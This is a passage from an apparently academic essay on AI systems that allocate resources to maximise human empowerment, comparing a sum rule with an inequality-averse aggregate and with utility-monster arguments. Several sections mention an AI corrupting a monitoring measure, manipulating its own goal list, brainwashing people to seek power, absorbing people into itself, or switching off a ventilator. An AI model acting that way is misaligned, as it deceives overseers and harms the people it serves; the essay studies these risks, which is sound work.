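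Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a separate check that such goals would not inflate. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain a goal picked at random from the list, and converts the difference into a minimum for goal revelation. If people attain their goal 90% of the time, and each course of events satisfies on average one of eight goals, the minimum is 2.25 bits out of a possible 3. If every goal on the list would come true anyway, the minimum is 0. Operators could estimate these rates from records of how people use a system, if they know which goal each person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the result for monitoring and not for training, because rewarding a system for a measurement could teach it to corrupt the measurement.

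The check still depends on the list of goals, and an AI system that maximises capability-based power would benefit from a favourable list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have announced a companion paper on how such a system could manipulate the choice of its own goals for this list, and on a change to its architecture meant to prevent this.

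## How people and the AI itself could exploit the rule

The earlier examples treat conversion rates as fixed, but people can change their own rates, and they have a reason to if they know that an AI system follows the sum rule. Heitzig and Potham leave this behaviour out of their model, assuming that people cannot observe the system's policy and adapt only to what it has already done. But a rule for sharing out public resources would be hard to hide for long, because people can see who receives what.

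In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham give the system a reason to be predictable, which makes it more useful but also easier to exploit. The system assumes that people expect the worst action its earlier commitments allow, so it can raise their power by promising, for instance, to respond to certain spoken commands in fixed ways.

### Racing for the higher rate

Suppose Ada and Ben both have a rate of 1.0, and the system will soon give ten units of a resource to whichever of them has the higher rate. Until then, each can practise, and every hour of practice raises a person's rate by 0.002. The ten units are worth 100 hours of work to either of them, and neither can recover the hours they spend practising.

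Economists call this kind of contest an all-pay auction, because the losers pay their bids too. If Ada planned to practise for 40 hours, Ben could win with 41, so neither has a safe plan. In equilibrium, each picks a number of hours at random between 0 and 100. If Ben does this, x hours of practice give Ada an x% chance of a prize worth 100 hours, so on average she gains exactly what she spends. Together they practise for 100 hours on average, as much as the prize is worth. With ten equal contestants, each practises less, but the average total is still 100 hours.

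The winner practises for 67 hours on average, which raises the total from 10 bits to about 11.3, while the loser's 33 hours produce nothing. If the contestants raise their rates by acquiring worthless options, the winner's effort produces nothing of value either.

Only the difference between the rates matters, so Ada could also win the ten units by lowering Ben's rate. If an hour spent breaking his tools lowers his rate by 0.004, it helps her twice as much as an hour of practice. The system then gives her the units even though she is no better at using them than before.

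The race is less wasteful if one person starts ahead. Suppose Ben would need 30 hours of practice to catch up with Ada. In equilibrium, there is a 30% chance that he doesn't practise at all, and they practise for a combined 70 hours on average instead of 100. On average, Ada gains the equivalent of 30 hours and Ben gains nothing. With a lead of 100 hours or more, Ada doesn't need to practise, because catching up would take Ben at least as many hours as the prize is worth.

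Imprecise measurement also weakens the incentive. If the system's estimates are so noisy that each person's chance of winning is proportional to their hours of practice, two equal contestants each practise for 25 hours, and together they use up half the prize. When returns diminish, people gain little by competing. In the example with menus, a 10% advantage brought Ada only about 0.05 units more than an even split.

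### A lead that grows

Practice is not the only way to raise a rate. People may also become better at using a resource by receiving it, as a workshop does when it buys better tools with its earnings. Suppose Ada starts at 1.1 bits per unit and Ben at 1.0. The system allots ten units per period, and the rate of whoever receives them grows by 5%. Ada receives the first ten units, which widens her lead, so she receives the next ten as well. After 20 periods she has gained

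10 × 1.1 × (1 + 1.05 + 1.05² + … + 1.05¹⁹) ≈ 364 bits

and Ben has gained none. Her rate is now about 2.9, and his is still 1.0.

The system chose Ada each time based only on the current period. A far-sighted maximiser, which compares totals over all 20 periods, would make the same choice.

| Who receives the ten units | Ada's bits | Ben's bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada in every period | 364 | 0 | 364 |
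| Each of them in ten periods | 138 | 126 | 264 |
| Ben in every period | 0 | 331 | 331 |

Giving each of them half the periods lowers the total by 100 bits, or more than a quarter, because each then gets only half as many chances to improve. The loss would be much smaller if half an allotment were enough to make a person's rate grow by the full 5%. The system could then give both people five units in every period, for a total of 347 bits.

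How far ahead the system looks can change who receives everything. If Ben's rate would grow by 6% per period and Ada's by 5%, a short-sighted system would choose Ada every time and never find out how fast Ben could improve. A system that looks 19 or more periods ahead would give everything to Ben, while one that looks 18 or fewer ahead would give everything to Ada. The system would not divide the resource between them in any of these cases.

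Compounding also makes the race start earlier. The first allotment now determines the next nineteen, so winning it is worth hundreds of bits instead of about 11. Someone who falls behind has little reason to keep trying. After ten periods, Ben would have to raise his rate by 79% to catch up.

### Making a position costly to undo

Ada's position is still not secure, because someone else might develop a higher rate. She can protect herself through entrenchment, which means making her option set hard to reduce or making other people's options depend on it.

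Suppose Ada holds ten units of copper, each giving her 1.1 bits of empowerment, and Ben invents a tool that raises his rate to 1.5 bits per unit. The sum rule would normally move all the copper to him. But if Ada has soldered hers into a machine, and dismantling it would recover only 60% of the metal, taking a unit from her would reduce her empowerment by 1.1 bits and increase Ben's by only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. So she keeps it all. At these rates, she keeps the copper as long as less than 73% of it would survive the transfer. She would keep it even if soldering reduced her own rate to 1.0, so she may be willing to give up some of her options to protect the rest.

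A person can also exploit the rule by making others depend on them. Suppose Ada has a generator that gives her 5 bits, and Ben would get 8 bits from it. Nine neighbours each have a lamp that runs on its own battery. The sum rule would give the generator to Ben. Ada then offers the neighbours free electricity, and they accept and throw their batteries away. If the generator moved now, Ada would lose 5 bits and the neighbours would lose 9 in total, while Ben would gain only 8, so the system leaves it with her. The neighbours have the same options as before, but those options now depend on Ada keeping the generator.

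This protects Ada only while what she provides is hard to replace. Moving the generator would add 3 bits to total empowerment if the neighbours had batteries. If buying nine new batteries would lower the total by less than 3 bits, the system will buy them and then move the generator. Ada therefore benefits if replacements are hard to provide, for example because she has fitted the neighbours' lamps with plugs that work only with her generator.

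A far-sighted system might try to discourage such arrangements by announcing that it will ignore them, as some governments refuse to pay ransoms. But once the neighbours depend on Ada, ignoring the arrangement would lower the total. Ada can therefore predict that a system that chooses the best total in each new situation will back down.

### Adding claimants

People could also increase their share by adding claimants. This gains nothing when returns are constant, because Ada and a second claimant with the same rate would together attract no more resources than Ada would alone. But it can undo the protection that diminishing returns give weaker people.

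In the example with menus, Ada received 5.05 of the ten units and Ben 4.95. Now suppose Ada sets up ten companies, and the system counts each one as a separate claimant with its own menu, in place of her. Each company receives about 0.92 units, which gives them 9.17 in total and leaves Ben with 0.83. Ada's share grows because each company starts at the beginning of its own menu, where the first units add the most bits, even though she is no better at using the resource than before.

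This kind of manipulation depends on who is counted. The axioms that Heitzig and Potham propose for combining people's power include anonymity, which means that only the number of people at each level of power matters, not who they are. The sum rule has the same property. This prevents favouritism, but it also means that the formula doesn't distinguish ten people from one person with ten companies, so someone has to decide who is counted before the calculation starts.

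Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* leans towards a broad view of what counts as an agent. It describes organisations and corporations as forms of agents, and suggests recognising agents by the high channel capacity between their actions and future states of the world. By that test, anyone who can build a machine with many independent outputs can create another agent whose empowerment counts. Cannell leaves open how to combine the empowerment of many agents, but mentions that treating them as one coordinated agent might work. Ada's companies would then add to the total only if they could bring about something that nobody could before.

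Software agents are even harder to count than companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI agent that offers to speed up a user's home internet connection. Once the user accepts, the agent makes seventeen copies of itself and calls in other companies' models, some of which vanish when the job is done. The group might count as one agent, eighteen or more, or something in between. The paper is about legal liability, but a system that divides resources among claimants would face the same question.

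One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It would hold property in its own name, and a digital certificate would link each of its actions to the company. This would help with the sum rule, because the system could trace every A-corp to its owners and count only them. But an owner could still have a very large option space.

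Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to settle into stable units with coherent goals. The agents in charge would guard the company's money and computing power by sharing control only with agents that have the same goals, and badly organised companies would run out of resources. That argument would be weaker if the system gave each A-corp its own share of resources. Splitting one company into ten would then bring in more resources, so the companies that survived might be the ones that split most often.

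### False preferences and real switches

Similar problems arise when an AI system serves people by learning what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act, infers their preferences, and maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about their own payoff, so they may gain by misleading the robot.

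The obvious way to do this is to exaggerate. Suppose a robot sets the temperature of a shared room to the average of what two people choose when each is alone in it. Ada wants 22 degrees and Ben wants 18, so if both are honest, the robot chooses 20. If Ada instead chooses 26 when alone, the average becomes 22, which is what she wanted. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper with the same main title, show that a person can quickly compute the best deception of this kind against a common family of learning methods.

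People do not always gain by misrepresenting what they want. In the first paper, Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people who demonstrated their preferences to a robot on a small grid. When both people valued some of the same things, the second person did best by acting honestly. When they had nothing in common, the second person did better by taking a route that misrepresented their preferences.

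A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what better design can achieve. If a procedure involves no chance and gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it must either let one person decide or allow only two possible outcomes. The theorem applies here when people care much more about what the robot will do later than about the demonstration itself. If demonstrations have consequences of their own, lying has a drawback for the liar, as when Ada has to sit in a room at 26 degrees.

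Fickinger and colleagues prove that if these direct consequences matter enough, everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In one of their examples, three people vote on three options. If a vote affects only the collective decision, one third of the possible preferences are open to manipulation. If each voter also experiences the option they vote for, and cares about this as much as the collective decision, the share falls to one ninth.

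A system that maximises empowerment doesn't ask or try to infer what people want, so Ada can't gain by pretending to like warm rooms. She has to obtain switches, machines or employees that really increase what she can do. This usually costs more than pretending, so fewer people can afford it. She might fool the system with fake switches, but a test would expose them.

But people are deterred from lying because it forces them to act against their own preferences, and acquiring options doesn't. Ada may enjoy having her new machines even if the system gives her nothing in return. The system also has no false information to discover, since her rate really is higher. A robot can correct its estimate when it finds out that someone exaggerated, but once people have competed to raise their conversion rates, switching to another rule won't undo the soldered copper, the broken tools or the neighbours'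 dependence on the generator.

### Changing the person

The AI system can also create an empowerment monster itself. Suppose it has 200 units to allocate over time, and Ada gains 1.1 bits per unit while Ben gains 1.0. Giving everything to Ada yields 220 bits. Spending one unit on training her increases the total if her rate rises by at least 0.006, because the higher rate applies to the other 199 units. Training both people would waste a unit, since only one of them will receive the rest. If training would raise Ada's rate to 1.2 and Ben's to 1.3, the system would train Ben and then give him everything.

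Steven Byrnes raised a more troubling possibility in a reply to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to a person on Tuesday. Or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person to want more power, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes considered the first good and the second bad, and asked how the formula would distinguish them.

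Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans could generate wealth for a person more effectively than it could turn them into someone who generates it. That might not hold in every case. In his own post, Cannell describes persuading people to seek more empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit", and expects an AI to change aspects of our minds once they become the main limit on what we can do. He argues that such changes would probably be in our long-term interest, because power is useful for almost any goal.

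The definition of empowerment offers a partial defence. Channel capacity is calculated for the best possible use of a person's controls, so making Ada hungrier for power doesn't raise her empowerment at that moment. The system has an incentive to change what she wants only when it predicts how much empowerment she will have later. Suppose it scores people a year after giving them ten units, and Ada will have spent 30% of hers on dinners and holidays by then. Her effective rate is 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 bits per unit, so she would have 7.7 bits. Ben would spend nothing and have 10, so the system gives him the units. If it could talk Ada out of spending, she would have 11, so persuading her is worthwhile if it uses up less than one bit. If she knows the rule, she has a reason to stop spending even without being persuaded.

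Byrnes's follow-up post from November 2022, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, argues that the AI would have a reason to stop people from wanting to trade their power for things they value, such as beauty and friendship. In replies included in the post, Cannell suggests using a learned model of people's short-term wants, so that the system also places some value on people using their power. He adds that an AI built to maximise people's empowerment in 2048 would be indifferent to how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would avoid this problem. But until that date, the system would still favour people who save their power over people who use it.

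Cannell also thinks any workable scheme needs a conservative definition of the humanity it is meant to empower. Otherwise the AI could merge people into itself and count its own power as theirs.

Capability-based power gives the system a more direct reason to change people, because it depends on how well they make decisions. Heitzig and Potham note that if β, the measure of decision quality, varies with circumstances, the system has an incentive to create circumstances that raise β. They intend this, since they want the system to improve human cognition. The effect depends on how the system combines people's power. Suppose a teacher can raise one person's β by one unit, and everyone chooses from the menu that suits them best. Raising β from 1 to 2 adds about 1.0 bit of power, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds about 1.4. If the system added up people's power, which Heitzig and Potham do not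 propose, it would send the teacher to the person who already makes better decisions.

### Rebuilding the surroundings

A system can also raise someone's conversion rate by adapting their surroundings to them, without changing the person. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) show how much the best surroundings depend on the user's body. They simulated an agent in a small, Minecraft-inspired world of earth blocks. The agent can move, pick up one block at a time, put it down elsewhere or destroy it. Before each action, it tries 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions in a model of the world and counts the different places it could end up. It then takes the action that leads to the highest count.

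The researchers ran the same program with three bodies. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. An agent that could fly treated the blocks as obstacles and destroyed them to clear a shaft through the middle of the world. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it couldn't get out of any hole it dug.

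Salge and colleagues then estimated each body's empowerment in the worlds the others had made. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment in its own world than the other would have had there. The agent that could neither climb nor fly was at a disadvantage in most worlds, including its own, which it had left almost unchanged.

These agents lived alone and sought only their own empowerment, so the experiment did not test the sum rule. But it suggests how an AI system could create an empowerment monster through what it builds. If the system expects a climber to gain slightly more from staircases than a flyer would gain from a shaft, it builds staircases. The next time it measures how well each agent uses the space, the climber's advantage is larger, partly because of those staircases. A shaft for the flyer would be harder to reverse, because destroyed blocks don't come back and a climber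 who arrived later would have fewer to build with.

Rebuilding does not always create a monster. Salge and colleagues point out that a second agent with a similar body could use the first one's staircase and would immediately gain empowerment. The danger is greatest when people differ in what they can use, as when one person builds a staircase and another uses a wheelchair.

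## How far the comparison with the utility monster holds

Utilitarians add up welfare, while the sum rule adds up options, so a reply that protects utilitarianism from Nozick's utility monster may not protect the sum rule from empowerment monsters.

### Pleasure and options

Nozick's utility monster is hypothetical, and a real one would be hard to recognise. If a neighbour said that apples gave him a hundred times as much pleasure as they gave anyone else, we couldn't tell from his behaviour whether that was true. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive constant changes none of their choices. Choices show how strong a preference is compared with the same person's other preferences, but comparing it with someone else's takes further assumptions.

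Some people already have far more options than others, and anyone can observe some of these differences. An inspector could count a factory owner's machines and test whether they respond to her. Bits also provide a common unit for comparing people's empowerment. A person's score still depends on the resolution, the time horizon and whether tools count as part of their owner. But once the designers of an AI system have settled these, they can't easily deny that one person has more bits than another.

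A utilitarian who gives everything to Nozick's monster can say that the monster benefits more than everyone else loses. A defender of the sum rule can say this only if each bit of empowerment is worth something to its holder, and about as much to one person as to another. In the panel of lights example, 100 bits may be worth nothing. Extra options can also conflict with what a person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* describes this as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, because pursuing one goal can limit a person's capacity to pursue others. For example, having a child rules out many ways of spending an evening, so an assistant that counted only a person's options might discourage her from having one.

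The objection to the sum rule is stronger than Nozick's in one respect, because Ben could lose everything to give Ada options that do her no good.

### Whether we can imagine such a being

In the best-known reply to Nozick, *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) argues that giving the monster all of humanity's resources would produce the most happiness only if its life were millions of times as much worth living as other people's. We cannot imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way", so Parfit concludes that we cannot use it to test a moral principle.

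A similar calculation for empowerment gives a large number that is easy to imagine. Suppose eight billion people each need one unit of electricity to survive the year, and survival preserves 40 bits of empowerment per person. The sum rule gives all the electricity to Ada only if she would gain more than 320 billion bits. Forty gigabytes of computer memory contain 320 billion cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. If the memory counts as part of Ada and she can set every cell as she likes, she has that many bits.

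The system could give Ada 40 gigabytes and still keep everyone alive. But if it could always add more memory, it would compare using each unit of electricity for memory with using it to keep people alive. The power that runs one patient's ventilator could run many billions of memory cells, so under these assumptions a system following the sum rule would switch off the ventilator.

Parfit's doubt therefore doesn't protect the sum rule from the objection. We can easily imagine someone with 320 billion bits of empowerment, and if we can't imagine how those bits could be worth eight billion lives, that is a reason to doubt the measure rather than the example.

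Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, objects that Parfit's requirement is too strict, because a utility monster needs only to gain more from each additional unit of resources than others do. Subtracting a large constant from its welfare could make it worse off than its victims without changing how a utilitarian would divide the resources. The objection is right about the monster's level of welfare, but the monster's gain must still exceed everyone else's combined loss. If billions of people would starve, that gain has to be enormous, whatever the monster's initial welfare.

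A defender of the sum rule might reply that nobody has so many options. Parfit rejects this kind of reply in a footnote. He gives the example of someone who believes that only suffering matters. That person must think it best if all life on Earth were painlessly destroyed, and cannot defend the view by saying that we are unable to do it. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, makes a similar point against Parfit, arguing that a theory may have to deal with monsters that are merely possible, and that people may one day be able to build one.

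Stroppa's *The Monstrous Conclusion* considers another version of the problem, the claim that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single person. Nobody is harmed and there is no inequality, because the other people never exist. Stroppa argues that many theories of population ethics imply this claim, and that we can find it implausible without picturing that person's life. We only have to understand that no amount of welfare in it would be enough.

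The sum rule has the same implication when we use it to compare populations of different sizes. A hundred billion people with 40 bits each have 4 trillion bits between them, so by this rule one person alone with 4 trillion and one independent switches would be better. Stroppa mentions that an upper limit on individual welfare would block the conclusion, and some philosophers think that a happy life cannot keep improving as it gets longer, but the definition of empowerment contains no such limit.

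### When returns diminish

Utilitarians can also reply that extra resources do less for people who already have many. According to *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, a blog post, small improvements for a hundred other people outweigh a reduction in a trillionaire's utility. This is plausible for welfare, since another million dollars would hardly make a trillionaire happier. The reply applies to empowerment only if each extra option also adds less when someone already has many, as an extra dish does on a long menu.

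Barta classifies utility monsters by the shape of their returns. One easily overlooked type gains less than other people at first, but its rate never falls. Suppose Ben spends his units on a menu, so that y units give him log₂(1 + y) bits, while Ada gains a constant 0.5 bits per unit from switches. Ben's first unit gives him a full bit, so he has priority at first. Once he has about 1.9 units, a small additional amount would give him less than it would give Ada, so she receives all the rest. With a budget of 1,000 units, he gets 1.9 and she gets 998.1. Diminishing returns therefore protect Ben only up to a point if Ada's returns are constant.

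Ponthiere shows that people can also attract resources by living longer, even when everyone's returns diminish. Suppose two people benefit equally from what they use in any one year, but one of them lives K times as long. The longer-lived person spreads resources over more years, uses less in each, and so gains more from another unit. If the two groups are equally large, a utilitarian leaves each short-lived person with this fraction of an even share:

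2 / (1 + K)

Ponthiere divides Australians at the median age at death and estimates that K is about 1.4, which leaves the shorter-lived half with 83% of an even share. Few people would call this gap monstrous. The longer-lived half would have to live 19 times as long as the other half to reduce that share to 10%.

The formula also applies to empowerment if Ada takes K times as many steps as Ben within the time horizon, each step uses up its own resources, and both have the same diminishing returns at each step. If K = 1,000, Ben gets 0.2% of an even share. Such a large difference in speed doesn't occur between two people, but it might between a person and a machine.

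### Digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom argue that such differences could arise in welfare itself. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". They expect some digital minds could qualify, assuming suitably designed software can be conscious.

They list nine ways this could happen. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, live cheaply and run fast. They could feel pleasure more of the time, or more intensely than any human can. Their preferences could be easy to satisfy or unusually strong. They could surpass people in things such as knowledge and friendship, and they could be built at whatever size yields the most welfare for its cost.

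Some of these advantages are very large. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. A digital mind might also live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, until speeds approach the limits of technology, doubling the hardware would roughly double the speed. Returns would then be nearly constant over a wide range, which weakens the diminishing-returns reply even for utilitarians.

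Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to give all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them. They don't recommend this, and suggest instead a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. By utilitarian standards, this is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. For humans, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the economy vastly richer. Shulman and Bostrom think keeping such an agreement stable is the harder problem, since a strict maximiser would have a reason to take the humans' 0.01% too.

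*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the argument confuses one being that outweighs us with many beings that outweigh us together. Copying produces more claimants, none of whom has to be a monster. Ponthiere accepts a "collective utility monster" because the number of beneficiaries doesn't matter to Nozick's critique.

Speed, copying and low running costs would give digital minds more options as well as more welfare, while intense pleasures and easily satisfied preferences would increase only their welfare. The empowerment version of the problem is also harder to avoid, because a machine has empowerment whether or not it feels anything. Many utilitarians could ignore digital minds that turned out to have no experiences, but here the designers would have to exclude machines explicitly. Even then, a machine's options might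 still count as its owner's.

### Accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians accept that the monster should get everything. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, makes this easier to believe by imagining a monster that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. Each unit of some unowned resource could spare either an ordinary person a week of mild suffering or the monster a year of agony. Chappell finds it very plausible that the monster should get all of it. The example also avoids Parfit's doubt, because the monster can gain an enormous amount without its life becoming unimaginably good.

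Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's original case seems so much worse. We may fail to imagine the monster's enormous happiness and picture a being that gains only a little, or we may think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

Empowerment cannot be negative, so the closest parallel to Chappell's monster in agony is someone with no options. Suppose a patient is awake but completely paralysed, and equipment would add more bits of empowerment for her than for anyone else. It seems right to give it to her. But the sum rule would do so only because she gains the most bits from it, and if that stayed true, the system would keep giving her equipment after she had a million options and others had none. Chappell's case also relies on relief from agony being good for the monster, whereas a bit of empowerment need not be good for anyone.

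Another forum post, *Humans are utility monsters*, argues that we already accept the conclusion in practice. When people consider building a hydroelectric dam, nobody adds up the harm to the squirrels in the valley it will flood. The same could be said of options, since a dam gives people many and squirrels have few to lose. However, treating animals this way isn't right just because people do it.

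### Sen's case of the disabled person

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) raises a related objection that requires no extraordinary being. He returns to an example from *On Economic Inequality* (1973), in which a person with a disability gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian who divides a fixed income between them gives more to the pleasure-wizard. The disabled person is then "doubly worse off", because they get less utility from the same income and also have less income.

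The sum rule has the same defect. Suppose Rosa and Sam each start with one item on a menu, and each unit of a resource adds one more item. Sam can choose from his menu twice a minute, while Rosa, who has a motor impairment, can choose once. If each has m units, Sam's empowerment is 2 × log₂(1 + m) bits per minute and Rosa's is half that. An AI system could divide ten units between them in several ways.

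| Division | Rosa's units | Sam's units | Rosa's bits | Sam's bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 3 | 7 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 2.58 | 5.17 | 7.75 |
| Equal empowerment | 8 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 6.34 |

Rosa would need eight units to have as much empowerment as Sam. The sum rule gives her three, which is fewer than she would get in an even split.

Sen notes that this doesn't happen to everyone with a disability. A person may have less utility overall and still gain more from the next unit of income, and a utilitarian would then give them more. Likewise, a speech device might add more bits of empowerment for someone who cannot speak than anything else would add for anyone, and the sum rule would then favour providing it. The rule fails people who have few options and also gain little from the next unit of income, perhaps because adapted equipment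 costs more. This is a particular risk for people with the fewest ways to act, because empowerment grows in proportion to how many things a person can control at once and how fast they can control them.

Empowerment avoids one problem that Sen finds in utility. A disabled person who cannot leave the house may be as happy as anyone else because of a cheerful temperament or low expectations. Her disadvantage would then be missing from a count of utility but would still show up in a count of options.

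But even with a better measure, we would still have to choose how to combine people's scores. Sen favours equality of "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, but notes that someone could also use an index of them in a utilitarian way, judging each claim by how much meeting it would add to the index. The sum rule does the same with empowerment, measured in bits.

### Whether capable people help everyone

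The best defence of the sum rule is that capable people use their resources to widen other people's options. Suppose a thousand people could each receive one unit and gain one bit from it. If Ada received all thousand units instead, she would build roads, and each unit would add 0.01 bits for each of the thousand people, so they would each gain ten bits instead of one. Ada might still have far more options than anyone else, but nobody would lose, so she would not be a monster.

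The sum already includes these gains. Each unit Ada receives adds ten bits to other people's empowerment, which is why the system gives it to her. A defender who mentions the roads again is counting them twice. The defence also doesn't apply when the system would choose Ada even if she helped nobody, as it did when she gained 1.1 bits per unit and Ben gained 1.0.

Suppose each unit Ada holds in that example also gives Ben 0.2 bits. If she gets all ten units, he has 2 bits. If they get five each, he has 6 bits, 5 from his own units and 1 from hers. For Ben to do as well with no units of his own, each unit Ada holds would have to give him a full bit, as much as he would gain by holding it himself.

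The defence therefore depends on a prediction about what capable people will do, and there is little evidence for it in this literature. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how individuals affect other people's power, and call for game theory and empirical work on the question. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, more capable assistants did not consistently harm the bystander more, and the results depended strongly on the assistant's goal. These were AI assistants rather than people, but the finding suggests that capability alone is a poor guide to whether others will benefit.

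Some of the apparent benefits may also not be real, because the sum rule counts a lamp twice when Ada hires someone to operate it at her command.

The forecast fails where interference is strong. Suppose Ben already has 3 bits of his own, and each unit that Ada receives disturbs his activities enough to lower his empowerment by 0.05 bits. Each unit still adds 1.05 bits to the total if it goes to Ada, compared with 1.0 if it goes to Ben, so the system gives her all ten units and Ben's empowerment falls to 2.5 bits. The system would stop favouring her only if each unit lowered his empowerment by more than 0.1 bits. When a rod connects their dials, the power of Ada's pushes both makes her capable and causes the harm.

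## Rules that stop the strongest from taking everything, and what they cost

Under the inequality-averse aggregate that Heitzig and Potham propose, Ada no longer gets everything, because a bit counts for less the more power its holder already has. If Iₕ is the power of person h in bits, the aggregate is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ)

where the sum runs over all people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power.

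### Adding up disempowerment

Each person contributes a term, 2^(−ξI), that shrinks as their power grows. With ξ = 1, the term is 1 for someone with no choice, ½ for someone with 1 bit of power, ¼ for someone with 2 bits and about 0.001 for someone with 10. These terms measure disempowerment, and because of the minus sign in the formula for P, P is highest when their total is lowest. If all options are reliable, a person's term at ξ = 1 is one divided by the number of goals they can attain.

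Heitzig and Potham apply the formula to capability-based power. For simplicity, the examples here mostly assume that options are reliable and that people want them, so one bit of empowerment is also one bit of capability-based power.

Suppose an AI system that maximises P has ten units to divide between Ada, who gains 1.1 bits per unit, and Ben, who gains 1.0. If Ada gets x units, the total disempowerment is 2^(−1.1x) + 2^(−(10−x)). It is lowest when another small amount would help equally in either person's hands:

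1.1 × 2^(−1.1x) = 1.0 × 2^(−(10−x))

Taking logarithms gives 2.1x = 10 + log₂ 1.1, so Ada gets x ≈ 4.83 units and Ben gets 5.17. Under the sum rule, Ada got all 10. Ada now has 5.31 bits and Ben has 5.17, for a total of 10.48 bits instead of 11.

If rates are constant and both people receive something, the gap between them is

I₁ − I₂ = log₂(r₁ / r₂) ÷ ξ

where r₁ and r₂ are their conversion rates. At ξ = 1, Ada's 10% advantage is worth about 0.14 bits, and a thousandfold advantage would be worth about 10, however large the budget. A larger ξ narrows the gap. As ξ approaches zero, the results approach those of the sum rule, and below about 0.0125 Ada would again get all ten units.

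### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive P from nine axioms. Some are common in welfare economics, such as the requirement that P rise whenever anyone's power rises. A system that maximises P therefore never destroys options merely to make people equal. A less familiar axiom, *disempowerment focus*, says that adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, so that person's power can't offset anyone else's lack of it. Together with the more basic axioms, this axiom implies that P must depend on a sum with one term per person.

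Another axiom determines the shape of the terms. If everyone's goals took equally longer to attain, everyone would lose the same number of bits, and this must not change which of two situations ranks higher. Only three kinds of term have this property:

- terms that grow exponentially with a person's bits, as when we add up people's option counts,
- terms that grow in proportion to the bits, which gives the sum rule,
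- terms that rise towards a ceiling, which gives P.

Either of two further axioms would rule out the first two kinds. *Inequality aversion* requires P to rise when a bit moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, provided they don't swap places. Such a transfer leaves the sum of bits unchanged. *Limited trade-off* requires that some losses be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Under the sum rule, a large enough gain offsets any loss.

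Disempowerment focus also excludes the sum rule, because a person with unlimited power would make the sum infinite. Someone who thinks one bit of empowerment is worth the same whoever has it can therefore accept most of the axioms, but has to reject these three.

### How safe a person's last choice is

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it prevents the system from taking away one person's last yes-or-no choice to benefit another person who has at least one bit. The 2026 paper works out how far this protection extends. Suppose k + 1 people have one bit each, so that their terms add up to (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). If one of them loses her only choice, her term rises to 1, and the others' terms stay above zero whatever they gain. No gain to the others can make up for her loss if the original total was at most 1, which means that

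k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

At ξ = 1, this protects her against one other person, but not against two. Three people with one bit each have a total of 1.5. If the system takes away one person's choice and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the total falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so P ranks this outcome higher. To protect her against a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. At ξ = 1, gains of only 0.0000015 bits apiece to a million people with one bit each would outweigh the loss of her last choice.

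The protection is much stronger when the others already have a lot of power. If eight billion people have 40 bits each, their terms add up to only about 0.007. Taking away one person's last choice adds 0.5 to the total, which no gain to the other eight billion could offset. The risk is greatest where many people have very little power, because a small gain to each of them can outweigh the loss of one person's only choice.

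Heitzig and Potham concede that their axioms may seem extreme, but defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. At ξ = 1, though, P protects these rights only weakly, because two neighbours can override a person's right by gaining two bits each, and most people wouldn't call that a right.

Choosing a larger ξ doesn't remove the problem, because at any fixed value a large enough crowd can still outweigh one person. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) shows that this difficulty is general. Suppose tiny gains to any number of well-off people can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. Suppose also that copying the whole population doesn't change which of two situations is better, a condition called *replication invariance*. We must then accept maximin, which gives absolute priority to whoever has least,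 even when a tiny gain to that person imposes substantial losses on any number of others.

P satisfies replication invariance, because doubling the population doubles the sum in every situation. It is also not maximin, so it must let tiny gains to a large enough group outweigh one person's loss. An operator could raise ξ as the population grows, but the choice between two policies might then depend on how many identical villages the system serves.

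### Whether bounded goals keep monsters out

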